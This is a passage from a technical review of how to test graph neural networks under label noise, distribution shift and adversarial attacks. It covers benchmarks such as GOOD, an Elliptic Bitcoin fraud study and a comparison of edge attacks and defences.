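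Regularisation makes it harder for a model to memorise individual examples, for instance by randomly dropping edges or nodes during training. This relies on the assumption that correct labels follow patterns the model can learn easily, while wrong labels are exceptions it has to memorise. The assumption is reasonable for uniform noise but less so for a language model's labelling mistakes, which follow patterns of their own.

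No remedy works everywhere, and many do worse than no remedy at all. Kumar and Hemachandra compared a plain GCN with ten earlier remedies on Cora at 30% uniform noise. Nine scored lower than the GCN and one equalled it, while the two versions of LENS beat it by 1.0 and 1.5 points. NRGNN, which adds edges between similar nodes, was one of the nine, yet it clearly outperformed the GCN on Cora in NoisyGL. A remedy's benefit can therefore depend on the test set-up as much as on the noise.

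BeGIN reports similar results. Of the fourteen GCN-based remedies that ran on all ten graphs with the language model's mistakes, only four had a higher average accuracy than the GCN's 51.6%. The best remedy, NRGNN, reached 55.6%, while GraphSAGE reached 59.7% without any remedy. Nearly all of GraphSAGE's advantage over the GCN came from the four graphs where neighbours usually differ. On the other six, its average was only half a point higher.

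### Choosing settings without the correct labels

Researchers choose a model's settings, and often when to stop training, by its accuracy on a validation set. If the validation labels are noisy too, they can choose the wrong model. If 20% of those labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%. When the mistakes follow a pattern, a model that has learned to reproduce them can score up to 100%, so researchers will choose it over the perfect model. Uniform noise is less dangerous because a model cannot predict random mistakes on nodes it has not trained on, but it still makes a small validation set less reliable.

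A clean validation set avoids this problem but may make the test unrealistic. Someone who has only noisy labels cannot tune settings on clean ones, and someone who has clean labels might do better to train on them. Kumar and Hemachandra describe adding noise to the training data and tuning one of LENS's thresholds on the validation set. If the validation labels were clean, the results show how LENS performs when clean labels are available for tuning. NoisyGL uses noisy labels for training and validation and clean labels for testing, which is closer to what a user would face.

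Choosing when to measure can also leak the correct labels into a test. Kim and colleagues tried to detect wrong labels by their loss during training, since models tend to fit correct labels sooner. They scored detection on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. With GraphSAGE, the average score over ten graphs was 59.8% when they used the mean loss over all of training and 74.5% when they picked the best moment for each graph. They present both figures as reference points, but the lower one is the better guide to practice because picking the best moment requires knowing which labels are wrong.

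A remedy can also look good because its designers tuned it on the noise they built it for. Researchers developed most graph remedies on uniform and pairwise noise, and good results there may not predict performance on other types. In BeGIN, the relation between accuracy under these two types and accuracy under the language model's mistakes varied from graph to graph. BeGIN's comparison of remedies has a similar limit, because Kim and colleagues tuned every method separately for each graph under the same language-model noise they used to compare the methods. A stricter test would fix the settings under one type of noise and report accuracy under another.

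## Testing a model under distribution shift

Testers can add noise to any dataset, but to test a model under distribution shift they need test data that differ from the training data in a known way. A random split gives both sets the same distribution, so it cannot show how the model performs under shift. The tester has to choose what should differ based on the kind of shift the model is likely to encounter.

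### Four kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common each kind of input is | The probability of each label for a given input | A bank takes on shops, which have more payment partners than private customers. An account with a given neighbourhood is as likely to be fraudulent as before. |
| Concept | The probability of each label for a given input | How common each kind of input is | Most users of a currency exchange were fraudsters. Honest customers replace them, so a link to the exchange no longer suggests fraud. |
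| Label | How common each class is | The inputs within each class | The police arrest nine in ten fraudsters, whatever their methods. |
| Sub-population | The proportions of the groups | The groups themselves | A tenth of the training molecules are large, but half of the molecules in use are. |

The definitions of covariate and concept shift follow *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), which splits the joint distribution into the same two factors as before and lets only one of them change. Label shift meets neither definition because it changes both factors. For example, if fraudsters become rarer but behave the same way, fewer accounts have suspicious neighbourhoods, and those that do are less likely to be fraudulent.

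Sub-population shift can raise a model's error rate even if the model does no worse on any group. Suppose a model gets 5% of small molecules and 25% of large ones wrong. If 90% of the training molecules are small, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% on the training mixture. The error rises to 15% when half the molecules are large. Gui and colleagues count this as covariate shift, which is right if the group can be determined from the input, as a molecule's size can. But if two groups of customers have ego-graphs that look the same but different fraud rates, a new mixture also changes the probability of fraud for a given ego-graph.

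The term "domain generalisation" has two meanings, so readers have to check which one applies in a given paper. Wu and colleagues use it for a kind of shift in the data. Most authors use it for the goal of training a model on some domains so that it works on others it has never seen. A domain is a set of examples with a common source or property, such as one language or one range of sizes.

### Building a split

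The usual method is to sort the nodes or graphs by some property and train on one end of the order. Time is the natural choice when the data have dates. In *CGRL*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train on computer science papers published before 2014 and test on three later periods, the last being 2018 to 2020. Separate results for each period can show whether accuracy keeps falling as the papers get newer.

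Any graph can be split into training and test nodes by degree. On the citation graph Cora, for example, Lu and colleagues train on papers with many links and test on papers with few, as might happen if annotators labelled the best-known papers first.

Molecular datasets are often split by Bemis–Murcko scaffold, which consists of a molecule's rings and the chains between them, without the side groups. All molecules with the same scaffold go on the same side of the split, so a model cannot do well just by remembering training molecules that closely resemble the test molecules. Molecules can also be split by graph size, measured by the number of atoms.

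Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, derive splits from the graph structure alone, so they can apply them to any dataset. Two of their splits use PageRank, which measures how often a random walker visits each node:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha p$$

Here π holds the share of visits to each node, D holds the degrees, and α is the probability that the walker jumps to a new starting point instead of following an edge. The vector p gives the probability of each starting point. If all starting points are equally likely, π measures popularity, and the popular nodes form the training side. If every jump leads to the same node, π measures closeness to that node, and the training side is a compact region around it, which imitates a web crawler that discovers pages by following links.

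Their density split uses the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that have a link between them:

$$c_v = \frac{2\gamma_v}{d_v(d_v-1)}$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of v and $\gamma_v$ is the number of edges among its neighbours. Node v in the eight-node example has three neighbours and so three pairs. If only a and b were linked, its coefficient would be 1/3. Nodes with high coefficients form the training side.

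The size of each side matters as much as the property. Bazhenov and colleagues trained a GCN in the ordinary way on eight graphs and measured how much of its accuracy it lost on the shifted nodes:

| Share of nodes on the training side | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

Locality was the hardest split when the training side held half the nodes and the easiest when it held 90%. A training side that large reaches nearly every region of the graph, so distance from the starting node matters little. When nodes are split by density instead, the 90% cut leaves only the most extreme ones for the test, and the loss nearly doubles. A claim that a model "handles locality shift" is therefore incomplete without the cut-off.

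### Separate covariate and concept splits

The GOOD benchmark tests the same property under both covariate and concept shift. Its 11 datasets have one or two properties each, for a total of 17 properties. Each property has a covariate split, a concept split and a split without a shift, which makes 51 splits in all. Gui and colleagues compared ten training methods on these splits.

One of the datasets turns handwritten digits into coloured graphs. Colour has nothing to do with which digit a graph represents. The covariate split trains on five colours and tests on a colour absent from training. In the concept split, each colour mostly goes with one digit during training, but colour and digit are unrelated in the test set.

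Real molecules cannot be recoloured, so the researchers create a concept shift by choosing which molecules go into each set. Suppose most of the small molecules in the training set are active against a virus and most of the large ones are not. A model can then do well in training by counting atoms. If the pattern is reversed in the test set, counting atoms gives mostly wrong answers.

Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training data, gave these results on a scale of 0 to 100:

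| Dataset and property | Shift | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour | Covariate | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| Coloured digits, colour | Concept | 90.0 | 42.9 |
| HIV drug molecules, size | Covariate | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| HIV drug molecules, size | Concept | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| Computer science papers, year | Covariate | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| Computer science papers, degree | Covariate | 77.5 | 58.9 |

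Without a shift, the model scored 77.3 on the coloured digits. A correlation between colour and digit raised its score on familiar data to 90.0, but the model did badly once the correlation was gone. A rise in the ordinary test score can therefore be a sign that the model has found a shortcut. In the last two rows, which come from the same citation graph, the year of publication made almost no difference, while the number of links made a large difference.

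These figures also depend on how the researchers decided when to stop training. They chose the best version of each model using a shifted validation set. When they used unshifted validation data, the score on the HIV concept split fell from 63.3 to 44.8. A team without examples from the new conditions should expect a score closer to the lower figure. Lu and colleagues found a possible reason why the stopping point matters. On Cora split by degree, the statistical relation between a model's embeddings and the correct labels fluctuated throughout training, whereas it settled without a shift.

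Bazhenov and colleagues object that covariate and concept shifts usually occur together in practice. They add that researchers can properly create either shift alone only in artificial data or by adding artificial features.

Gui and colleagues acknowledge that GOOD's concept splits always include some covariate shift, because tying a property to the label also changes how common each input is. GOOD's covariate splits assume that the property used to split the data has no bearing on the label, which is true of a digit's colour but doubtful for properties of molecules. In *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that a molecule's weight correlates strongly with toxicity but does not cause it. If large molecules have a different mixture of labels from small ones, a split by size also changes the class frequencies.

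Testing on separate concept and covariate splits can show which kind of shift a method helps with. On the HIV dataset split by size, DIR, which tries to find the part of a graph that determines its label, raised the score from 63.3 to 72.6 on the concept split but lowered it from 59.9 to 57.1 on the covariate split. A mixed test could have hidden both effects. But a split by date or source is better for estimating how much performance a model will lose in use, because it keeps the mixture of shifts that actually occurred.

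### Does invariant learning beat ordinary training?

Invariant learning is meant to make a model rely only on relations that hold everywhere. It usually divides the training data into environments, such as years or ranges of molecule sizes, and penalises the model for behaving differently between them. In the earlier citation example, ordinary training gave a third of the weight to the citation index, although only the venue had a stable relation to the topic. An invariant method should reduce that weight, because the citation index is more useful in some environments than in others.

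Risk extrapolation (VREx) does this with a penalty on unequal losses. In essence, it minimises

$$\bar{R} + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_e)$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment e, $\bar{R}$ is the mean of those losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one model has losses of 0.10 and 0.30 in two environments, and another has 0.22 and 0.24. Ordinary training prefers the first, whose mean is 0.20 instead of 0.23. With λ = 10, the first model's total is 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 and the second's is 0.231, so VREx prefers the second.

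The last step of the model turns an embedding into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for embeddings for which the same last step is best in every environment. If the embeddings include the citation index, the best weight for it differs between environments, and IRM adds a penalty.

Both methods need environments that differ in how well the citation index works. If it works equally well in all of them, neither method has a basis for dropping it. Lu and colleagues note that environment labels are often unavailable for nodes, and that dividing the data artificially may introduce new shifts.

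GOOD-ZINC, a set of about 250,000 molecules whose solubility the model has to predict, gives mixed evidence on whether invariance helps. The table has the average absolute errors on the covariate split by size, where lower is better:

| Method | Gui and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| VREx | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| IRM | 0.240 | 0.584 |
| DIR | 0.548 | 0.422 |

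In the 2025 tests by Yin and colleagues, IRM's error was two and a half times that of ordinary training, but in the 2022 tests it was slightly lower than that of ordinary training. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence that invariance itself does harm. Yin and colleagues used a different GNN and gave all methods the same settings, which may suit some methods much better than others. On their chemical reaction data, IRM had an error of 15.3 even without a shift, compared with 4.4 for ordinary training, so it had a training problem there regardless of how it handles shift.

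IRM learned GOOD-ZINC's familiar molecules as well as ordinary training did, and it did slightly better on the concept split by size, with an error of 0.134 compared with 0.141. But it did worse on both covariate splits. Its error on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds was 0.231, compared with 0.166 for ordinary training, and the gap was much wider on unfamiliar sizes. Agreement between the training environments does not guarantee anything about molecules outside all of them. For example, if a model adds up its node embeddings, a molecule with twice as many atoms as those in training can produce a total far outside the training range.

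Yin and colleagues' new method had the lowest error on this split, 0.148. It divides each molecule into a part that causes the property and a part that merely correlates with it, and uses both in training. It also swaps the second part between molecules and trains the model to keep its embeddings similar after the swap. The error was still about three times the method's 0.047 on molecules of familiar sizes, and the comparison includes no scores from an independent team.

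Invariant learning showed little advantage on other datasets either. Across 34 shifted tests in GOOD, VREx had the best score on seven and IRM on three, and most methods performed about as well as ordinary training. EERM, a method by Qitian Wu and colleagues that edits edges to imitate new environments, raised accuracy from 14.3% to 24.6% on web pages from an unfamiliar university, but lowered it from 76.0% to 52.9% on an artificial graph with unfamiliar colours.

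Simpler methods are strong competitors to invariant methods. In tests by Bazhenov and colleagues, Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, and ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, had the best average ranks on shifted nodes. Anyone who proposes an invariant method should compare it with these as well as with ordinary training.

### A change in Bitcoin fraud

The Elliptic dataset contains a naturally occurring distribution shift. It covers 203,769 Bitcoin transactions over 49 time steps of about two weeks each, and its edges follow the flow of money. The company Elliptic labelled 46,564 of the transactions as licit or illicit. In the preprint *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (April 2026) trained models on steps 1 to 34 and tested them on steps 35 to 49.

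Illicit transactions, which the preprint calls fraud, made up 11.6% of the labelled training data and 11.1% at step 42. The rate then dropped to 1.8% at step 43 and 0.3% at step 46, when 3 of 960 labelled transactions were illicit. Maganti attributes the drop to the closure of criminal markets, stricter controls at exchanges and a fall in Bitcoin's price. By step 49, the rate was back at 11.8%.

The preprint measures success with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, with recall, the share of fraudulent transactions that the model flags:

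$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Under inductive training, with all test-period transactions withheld, a random forest scored 0.821. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees and does no message passing. Of the three GNNs, GraphSAGE scored 0.689, GAT 0.610 and GCN 0.503.

The random forest probably does outperform the neural networks on this dataset. Maganti used the test-period F1 to decide when to stop training the neural networks, which should have inflated their scores, yet the forest still scored higher. However, the forest also used information from the graph. Of the 165 features of each transaction, 71 summarise its immediate neighbours, so the forest's input already included the result of one round of message passing.

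GraphSAGE did far worse when training was transductive, with an F1 of 0.294, even though access to the test nodes is usually expected to improve the score. Maganti ran each version ten times with matching random seeds and attributes the whole gap to the test-period edges that the transductive model could use in training.

That explanation is doubtful. The preprint describes the time steps as separate components with no edges between them, so messages from test transactions could not have reached training transactions. Test data could still have affected training through batch normalisation, which rescales embeddings using averages over all nodes in the graph, a third of which belong to the test period, but it is unclear whether this could cause so large a loss. The preprint also lists four earlier GNN studies that trained transductively and scored between 0.70 and 0.77, which would be hard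 to explain if transductive training alone were so harmful. The two set-ups gave very different results, but the experiment did not isolate the reason.

### Correcting for a lower fraud rate

If only the fraud rate changes, as in pure label shift, nobody has to retrain the model. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Odds are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud, and the correction multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old:

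$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.003/0.997}{0.116/0.884} = \text{old odds} \times 0.023$$

A fraud probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. At the new rate the odds are 9 × 0.023 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21/1.21, or about 0.17. The evidence about the transaction is as strong as before, but the starting probability of fraud is much lower. A transaction is now more likely fraudulent than not only if the uncorrected model gives it a probability of at least 0.98.

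Maganti tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, and found that it did not help. We can infer little about the prior correction from this, because temperature scaling makes probabilities more or less extreme but cannot move them across 0.5. The prior correction lowers all the odds by the same factor and can reduce a transaction's probability from 0.90 to 0.17.

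The correction needs the new fraud rate, which a bank may not know until investigators have labelled recent cases. Under pure label shift, it can work out the rate from the share of transactions that the model flags. Suppose a model catches 70% of fraudulent transactions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If it now flags 1.21% of all transactions, the fraud rate is

$$\frac{0.0121 - 0.01}{0.70 - 0.01} \approx 0.003$$

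This works only if the model still catches 70% of fraud.

### Whether only the fraud rate changed

Maganti describes the Elliptic shift as a textbook case of label shift, in which fraud became rarer but otherwise stayed much the same. The model that catches 70% of fraud shows what should have happened in that case. The numbers are for 10,000 transactions:

| Fraud rate | Fraudulent, flagged | Honest, flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
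|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | 812 of 1,160 | 88 of 8,840 | 90% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 0.3% | 21 of 30 | 100 of 9,970 | 17% | 70% | 0.28 |

Precision collapses because the flagged transactions include fewer frauds and slightly more false alarms. Recall stays the same because the model classifies each fraudulent transaction as it did before. A fall in recall therefore implies that the fraudulent transactions have changed. With only 30 of them, chance could change recall a little, but not every time.

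The results for one version of GraphSAGE do not fit this pattern:

| Step | Fraud rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 0.360 | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 0.040 | 0.027 |

Recall had fallen by more than half before the fraud rate dropped. At step 49 the fraud rate was back at its training level, but the model caught only 4% of the 112 fraudulent transactions. If the low fraud rate had caused the failure, the model should have recovered.

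The model also became worse at ranking transactions, which label shift alone would not cause. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks fraud above other transactions, fell from 0.483 in steps 35–42 to 0.031 in steps 43–49. A random ranking would score about the same as the fraud rate, which was 3.7% (0.037) in the later steps. The model was therefore doing no better than chance, and changing the threshold could not have fixed that.

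Maganti bases the case for label shift on the distance between each step's features and the training features, which stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 with no jump at step 43. But this distance pools all transactions, and when fraud makes up 1.8% of them, fraudsters could change their behaviour completely and hardly affect it. A test for label shift would have to compare fraudulent transactions with earlier fraudulent ones, and licit transactions with earlier licit ones.

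The exact numbers in the table of recalls deserve little trust. They are too low to come from the GraphSAGE runs with an F1 of 0.689, whose recall over the whole test period was 0.670. The figure for step 46 also cannot be an average of ten runs, because it is above zero but below 0.033, the smallest nonzero average possible with three frauds to find. Still, Maganti reports that the random forest and the inductively trained GraphSAGE also collapsed after step 42 and did not recover when the fraud rate returned to normal.

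The most likely explanation is a mixture of label shift and a change in how criminals used Bitcoin, which supports the objection that pure shifts are rare. It also changes the remedy, because the prior correction would have lowered the fraud probabilities of a model that was already missing nearly all the fraud. Maganti recommends regular retraining on recent labels, which is right if the fraud has changed but would be unnecessary under pure label shift.

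### Real and shuffled edges

Maganti's preprint reports that GraphSAGE did better with random edges than with the real ones. The model's F1 was 0.290 on the real graph, 0.316 with no edges and 0.380 when Maganti kept the number of edges but chose their endpoints at random. Maganti concludes that the real edges hurt performance because they connect fraudulent transactions to licit ones and make the two look alike.

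The preprint's conclusion calls this experiment inductive, but it appears not to have been. GraphSAGE on the real graph had an F1 of 0.290 and a precision of 0.180, almost the same as in the transductive runs (0.294 and 0.182) and far from the inductive scores (0.689 and 0.709). According to the methods section, the experiment used an older procedure that trained on random batches of nodes and protected less well against leaks from the test period. The result therefore comes from a set-up in which GraphSAGE was performing badly for some other reason.

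In one comparison under the inductive protocol, however, the real edges helped a little. Maganti trained GraphSAGE with and without them, keeping everything else the same, and gave the resulting embeddings to a random forest. The forest scored 0.684 with the embeddings that used the real edges and 0.649 with those that did not. The original 165 features alone did much better, at 0.823.

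## Testing a model against an attacker

Testing a model against an attack requires testers to act as an attacker would, whereas tests for noise and distribution shift imitate changes to the data that nobody intends. Testers first write down a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attacker acts, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change and by how much. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without this information.

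### Goal, stage and knowledge

A *targeted* attack, which some papers call local, is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen node. A *non-targeted* or global attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Some papers use "targeted" differently. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, for example, uses it for any perturbation calculated using labels.

In a targeted test, the tester usually attacks one node, then restores the graph before attacking the next. Suppose changing one edge per target causes the model to misclassify 30 of 100 targets. Causing all 30 errors at once might take 30 changes, and some of them could cancel each other out. Global tests therefore use larger budgets, usually set as a share of the graph's edges. In a graph with 5,000 edges, a 5% budget allows 250 changes.

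An attack can take place after training, which is called evasion, or before it, which is called poisoning. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023; presented at NeurIPS 2022) note that evasion matters most for inductive training and poisoning for transductive training. In the transductive setting, an attacker can tamper with the test nodes' edges before the model is trained.

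Many tests assume a *grey-box* attacker, who knows less than a white-box attacker (who knows everything) but more than a black-box attacker (who knows almost nothing). Grey-box attackers have the training data and labels but not the model, so they train a substitute, called a surrogate, and plan the attack on it. The result depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real model. Ngo and colleagues used a GCN as the surrogate for the attack PR-BCD. PR-BCD was among the strongest attacks on GCNs, but in evasion tests on three other types of GNN it no longer outperformed the simpler attack FGA.

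### Four sets of permitted changes

*Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* divides attacks into manipulation, injection, universal and backdoor attacks. Each type allows the attacker different changes, so each needs its own budget and measure of success.

**Manipulation** changes the edges or features of existing nodes. The link between v and d in the eight-node example is a manipulation with a budget of one edge.

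**Injection** adds new nodes. An injection budget has to limit the number of new nodes, the number of links each may have, and the values of their features. If the bank accepted any value, a new account with a feature of −100 could flip almost any node in the toy model through a single link. If features must lie between −2 and 2, the worst new account has the same effect on v as d does.

**Universal** attacks use one fixed change for every target, such as a link to the same few nodes. They cost less because the attacker prepares the change only once. Their success rate cannot exceed that of an attacker who may pick a different change from the same set for each target:

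$$\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} s(v,\delta) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \max_{\delta} s(v,\delta)$$

Here s(v, δ) is 1 if the change δ misleads the model about node v and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of targets. A low success rate for a universal attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from tailored attacks.

**Backdoor** attacks plant a trigger, such as a particular node or small subgraph, and train the model to give a chosen answer when the trigger is present. Testers need to measure both how often the trigger produces that answer and how accurate the model is without the trigger. Accuracy matters because a model that always gave the chosen answer would score 100% on the first measure, but its owner would notice the problem immediately.

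The survey places all backdoor attacks in the training phase, yet it also describes one by Chen and colleagues (2022) that creates a trigger node without altering the model's parameters. That attack is closer to injection in what the attacker is allowed to change, so the threat model is a better guide to such cases than the name.

### What counts as unnoticeable

The survey requires an attacker's changes to be "imperceptible". For an image, the meaning is fairly clear, because a person can compare the original with the altered copy and see no difference. Nobody looks at a graph of 3,000 nodes that way. In a payment network, an investigator might look at one account's payments. If that account had only one partner before, a second would stand out, but a check on the whole network would miss it.

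Some tests, like those of Zügner and Günnemann, require an attack to leave the graph's degree distribution nearly unchanged. Mujkanovic and colleagues omit this condition, arguing that degree is only one arbitrary property of a graph, that the overall degree distribution has no clear relation to the class of any one node, and that the condition barely weakens attacks. A test could also require attacks to preserve homophily. According to the survey, injection attacks succeed largely because they severely damage homophily, but a defender could look for this damage, so attackers have designed injections that preserve homophily. Researchers can therefore test whether an attack is unnoticeable only if the threat model lists the checks that the altered graph has to pass.

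Testers assume that the original label is still correct after an attack, and requiring the change to be small also makes that assumption more plausible. The usual objection to the assumption is that a large enough change alters the correct label, or at least removes the evidence for it.

This can happen after only a few changes to a node's links. Suppose two classes are equally common, each neighbour shares a node's class with 80% probability, and the neighbours are independent. Each neighbour in class 1 multiplies the odds that the node is in class 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a node with three such neighbours has odds of 4³, or 64 to 1. Deleting one of these links or adding a link to a class 0 node divides the odds by 4. After three changes the odds are even, and after four they are 4 to 1 in favour of class 0.

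When a model gives the "wrong" answer after four edge changes, that answer is the one the false edges support, so no model that relies on those edges alone could do better. If the new edges record real events, the true label may have changed as well.

Published tests often use budgets of this size. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow targeted attacks up to twice as many changes as the target node has neighbours, which is six changes for a node with three. In real data, node features provide further evidence, so a good model may withstand more changes than the calculation suggests. Still, failures at small budgets are much better evidence of a flaw in the model than failures at large ones.

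### How the main defences work

**Graph cleaning** removes suspicious edges before the model uses them. Jaccard-GCN compares the features of linked nodes and cuts the edge if the features are too dissimilar. For two papers, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either. If one has 18 words, the other has 20, and they share 2, the similarity is 2/36, or about 0.06. SVD-GCN instead replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its broad patterns, because the changes made by one well-known attack mostly affect the fine detail.

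**Robust aggregation** changes how a node combines its neighbours' messages. The toy model takes a mean, which one extreme value can shift a long way, whereas a median is harder to shift. The values at v are 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 and −0.6, with a median of 0.5. Adding the link to d lowers the median only to 0.2, so v stays in class 1, whereas the mean fell to −0.12. Adding links to both d and e lowers the median to −0.2 and changes v's class. Related defences, including GNNGuard, keep the mean but give dissimilar neighbours little or no weight at each layer.

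**Adversarial training** prepares the model by attacking it during training:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(A', X), Y)$$

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the permitted graph A′ with the highest loss under the current weights θ, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In the toy model, suppose training sets a cut-off between v, which scores 0.35, and a class 0 account that scores −0.35. Ordinary training puts the cut-off halfway, at 0, but the worst single edge change lowers v's score to −0.12, which puts v in the wrong class. If the worst change for the other account raises its score only to −0.20, adversarial training can put the cut-off at −0.16, which keeps both accounts in the right class under attack.

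Adversarial training protects a model only against the changes used in training. The edge perturbations in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* only delete edges, so a model trained on them is not trained on added ones. The paper's own method instead perturbs the embeddings at every layer, since a change to edges, features or weights eventually changes the embeddings. According to the survey, adversarial training is slow and can overfit to the attacks it uses.

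Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that adversarial training must start from the clean graph. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, training would make the model stable around the altered version, which could reinforce the attack. They also attribute the gains that others had reported against edge attacks to additional techniques, and consider adversarial training unsolved for changes to graph structure.

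Other defences restrict the model itself or repair its output. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* presents one of each. GCORN constrains a GCN's weight matrices during training to limit how far a change in the features can move the embeddings. RobustCRF adjusts a trained model's predictions without changing the model, assuming that similar graphs should receive similar predictions.

A defence against one kind of change can make another kind easier. Suppose the toy model ignores any neighbour whose feature differs from the node's own by more than 1.5. The link to d no longer matters, because −2.0 is 2.2 away from v's 0.2. But an attacker who previously had to lower one feature by more than 1.4 to flip v can now do it by lowering v's own feature by 0.71, to −0.51. The filter then discards a, which is now 1.51 away, and the average of the remaining values is (−0.51 + 0.8 − 0.6)/3 = −0.10.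 Few designers test for this. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only SVD-GCN was meant to handle altered features, and in preliminary tests it was not much more robust to them than an undefended GCN.

### A benchmark of attacks and defences

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, from May 2026, tests many attacks and defences with the same procedure. It covers seven attacks, including the researchers' own simple baseline, and six graphs: three homophilous citation graphs, two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, and a larger citation graph with 169,343 papers. The number of defences is eight in the abstract but nine in the results.

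The abstract also reports over 453,000 experiments, though the appendix's breakdown adds up to about 433,000. More than three quarters of the runs served only to tune the models' settings. This tuning is one of the benchmark's strengths, since many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings that nobody had checked. Tuning changed attack success rates by about 5 points on average and by as much as 19.

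The table has the share of targets misclassified on the citation graph Cora when the attacker may change one edge:

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND (baseline) | 13.2% | 6.3% | 15.5% | 6.9% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 8.4% | 29.3% | 9.6% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 7.5% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 8.4% | 33.3% | 10.3% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 6.8% | 31.7% | 6.9% |
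| Nettack | 29.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 7.5% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 8.1% | 32.8% | 8.9% |

Each percentage comes from 750 attacks, with 50 targets in each of three runs on each of five data splits. Against an ordinary GCN, the optimised attacks succeeded roughly twice as often as the baseline, which chooses edges partly at random and partly by a simple rule based on degrees and features. Against GNNGuard, they lost nearly all of that advantage. The seven evasion rates for GNNGuard are within about two percentage points of each other, but each varied by roughly three to five points between runs, so the order of the attacks in that column means little.

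The baseline did even better against some other defences. On GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features, it was the strongest attack in 26 of 30 settings. The other attacks optimise their changes against an undefended surrogate model, so those changes may not work well against GRAND. Their low success rates are not good evidence that GRAND is robust, because the baseline, which chooses edges partly at random, usually did more damage.

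Testing a model against only one attack can make it look much more robust than it is. Nettack had the best average rank on the homophilous graphs. But on Squirrel, one of the Wikipedia networks, a single edge change by Nettack misled an undefended GCN on 1.9% of targets, while PR-BCD misled it on 69.9%.

A defence's performance also varies between graphs. With one edge changed, GNNGuard's misclassification rate, averaged over the seven attacks, was the lowest of any defence on all three smaller citation graphs, but on Squirrel it was 31.4%, the second highest of the eight defences tested there. On Chameleon, the other Wikipedia network, its rate was zero for every attack and budget because it had removed every edge. Deleting all the edges protects a model from edge changes but also removes any benefit of using a graph.

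The appendix wrongly describes low misclassification rates on these two networks as failures. It describes GRAND as deteriorating sharply because its rate dropped from 19.1% on homophilous graphs to 3.3% on heterophilous ones. In this benchmark, a lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded, which is how the main text treats it.

Only three of the attacks and two undefended models finished running on the largest graph within the 120 hours allowed per experiment. The best of the three attacks, SGA, which searches only a small area around the target, misled a GCN on 36.7% of targets with one change. Most published attacks and defences therefore remain untested on graphs as large as those companies use.

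### Which nodes the test attacks

The benchmark targets only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. This makes sense, since an attacker cannot cause an error that already exists, but it means that the attack success rate does not measure ordinary accuracy. Suppose a GCN classifies 85 of 100 nodes correctly and an attack misleads it on 30% of those 85. It still gets 59.5 right on average. A defended model that starts with 60 correct nodes and loses only 10% of them is left with 54, so it classifies fewer nodes correctly even though the attack succeeds less often against it. For the same reason, GNNGuard's attack success rate of zero on Chameleon does not show that it is accurate there.

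The targets are also far from a random sample. Of the 50 in each run, 10 have the most links, 10 have the fewest, 10 are random, and the other 20 are the nodes with the highest and lowest margins. The margin of a node is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_{y} - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

A node with a small margin is already close to being misclassified. Most earlier studies copied the selection used for Nettack, which consists of 10 high-margin nodes, 10 low-margin nodes and 20 random ones. This selection includes hardly any nodes with many links, because such nodes are rare in a typical graph.

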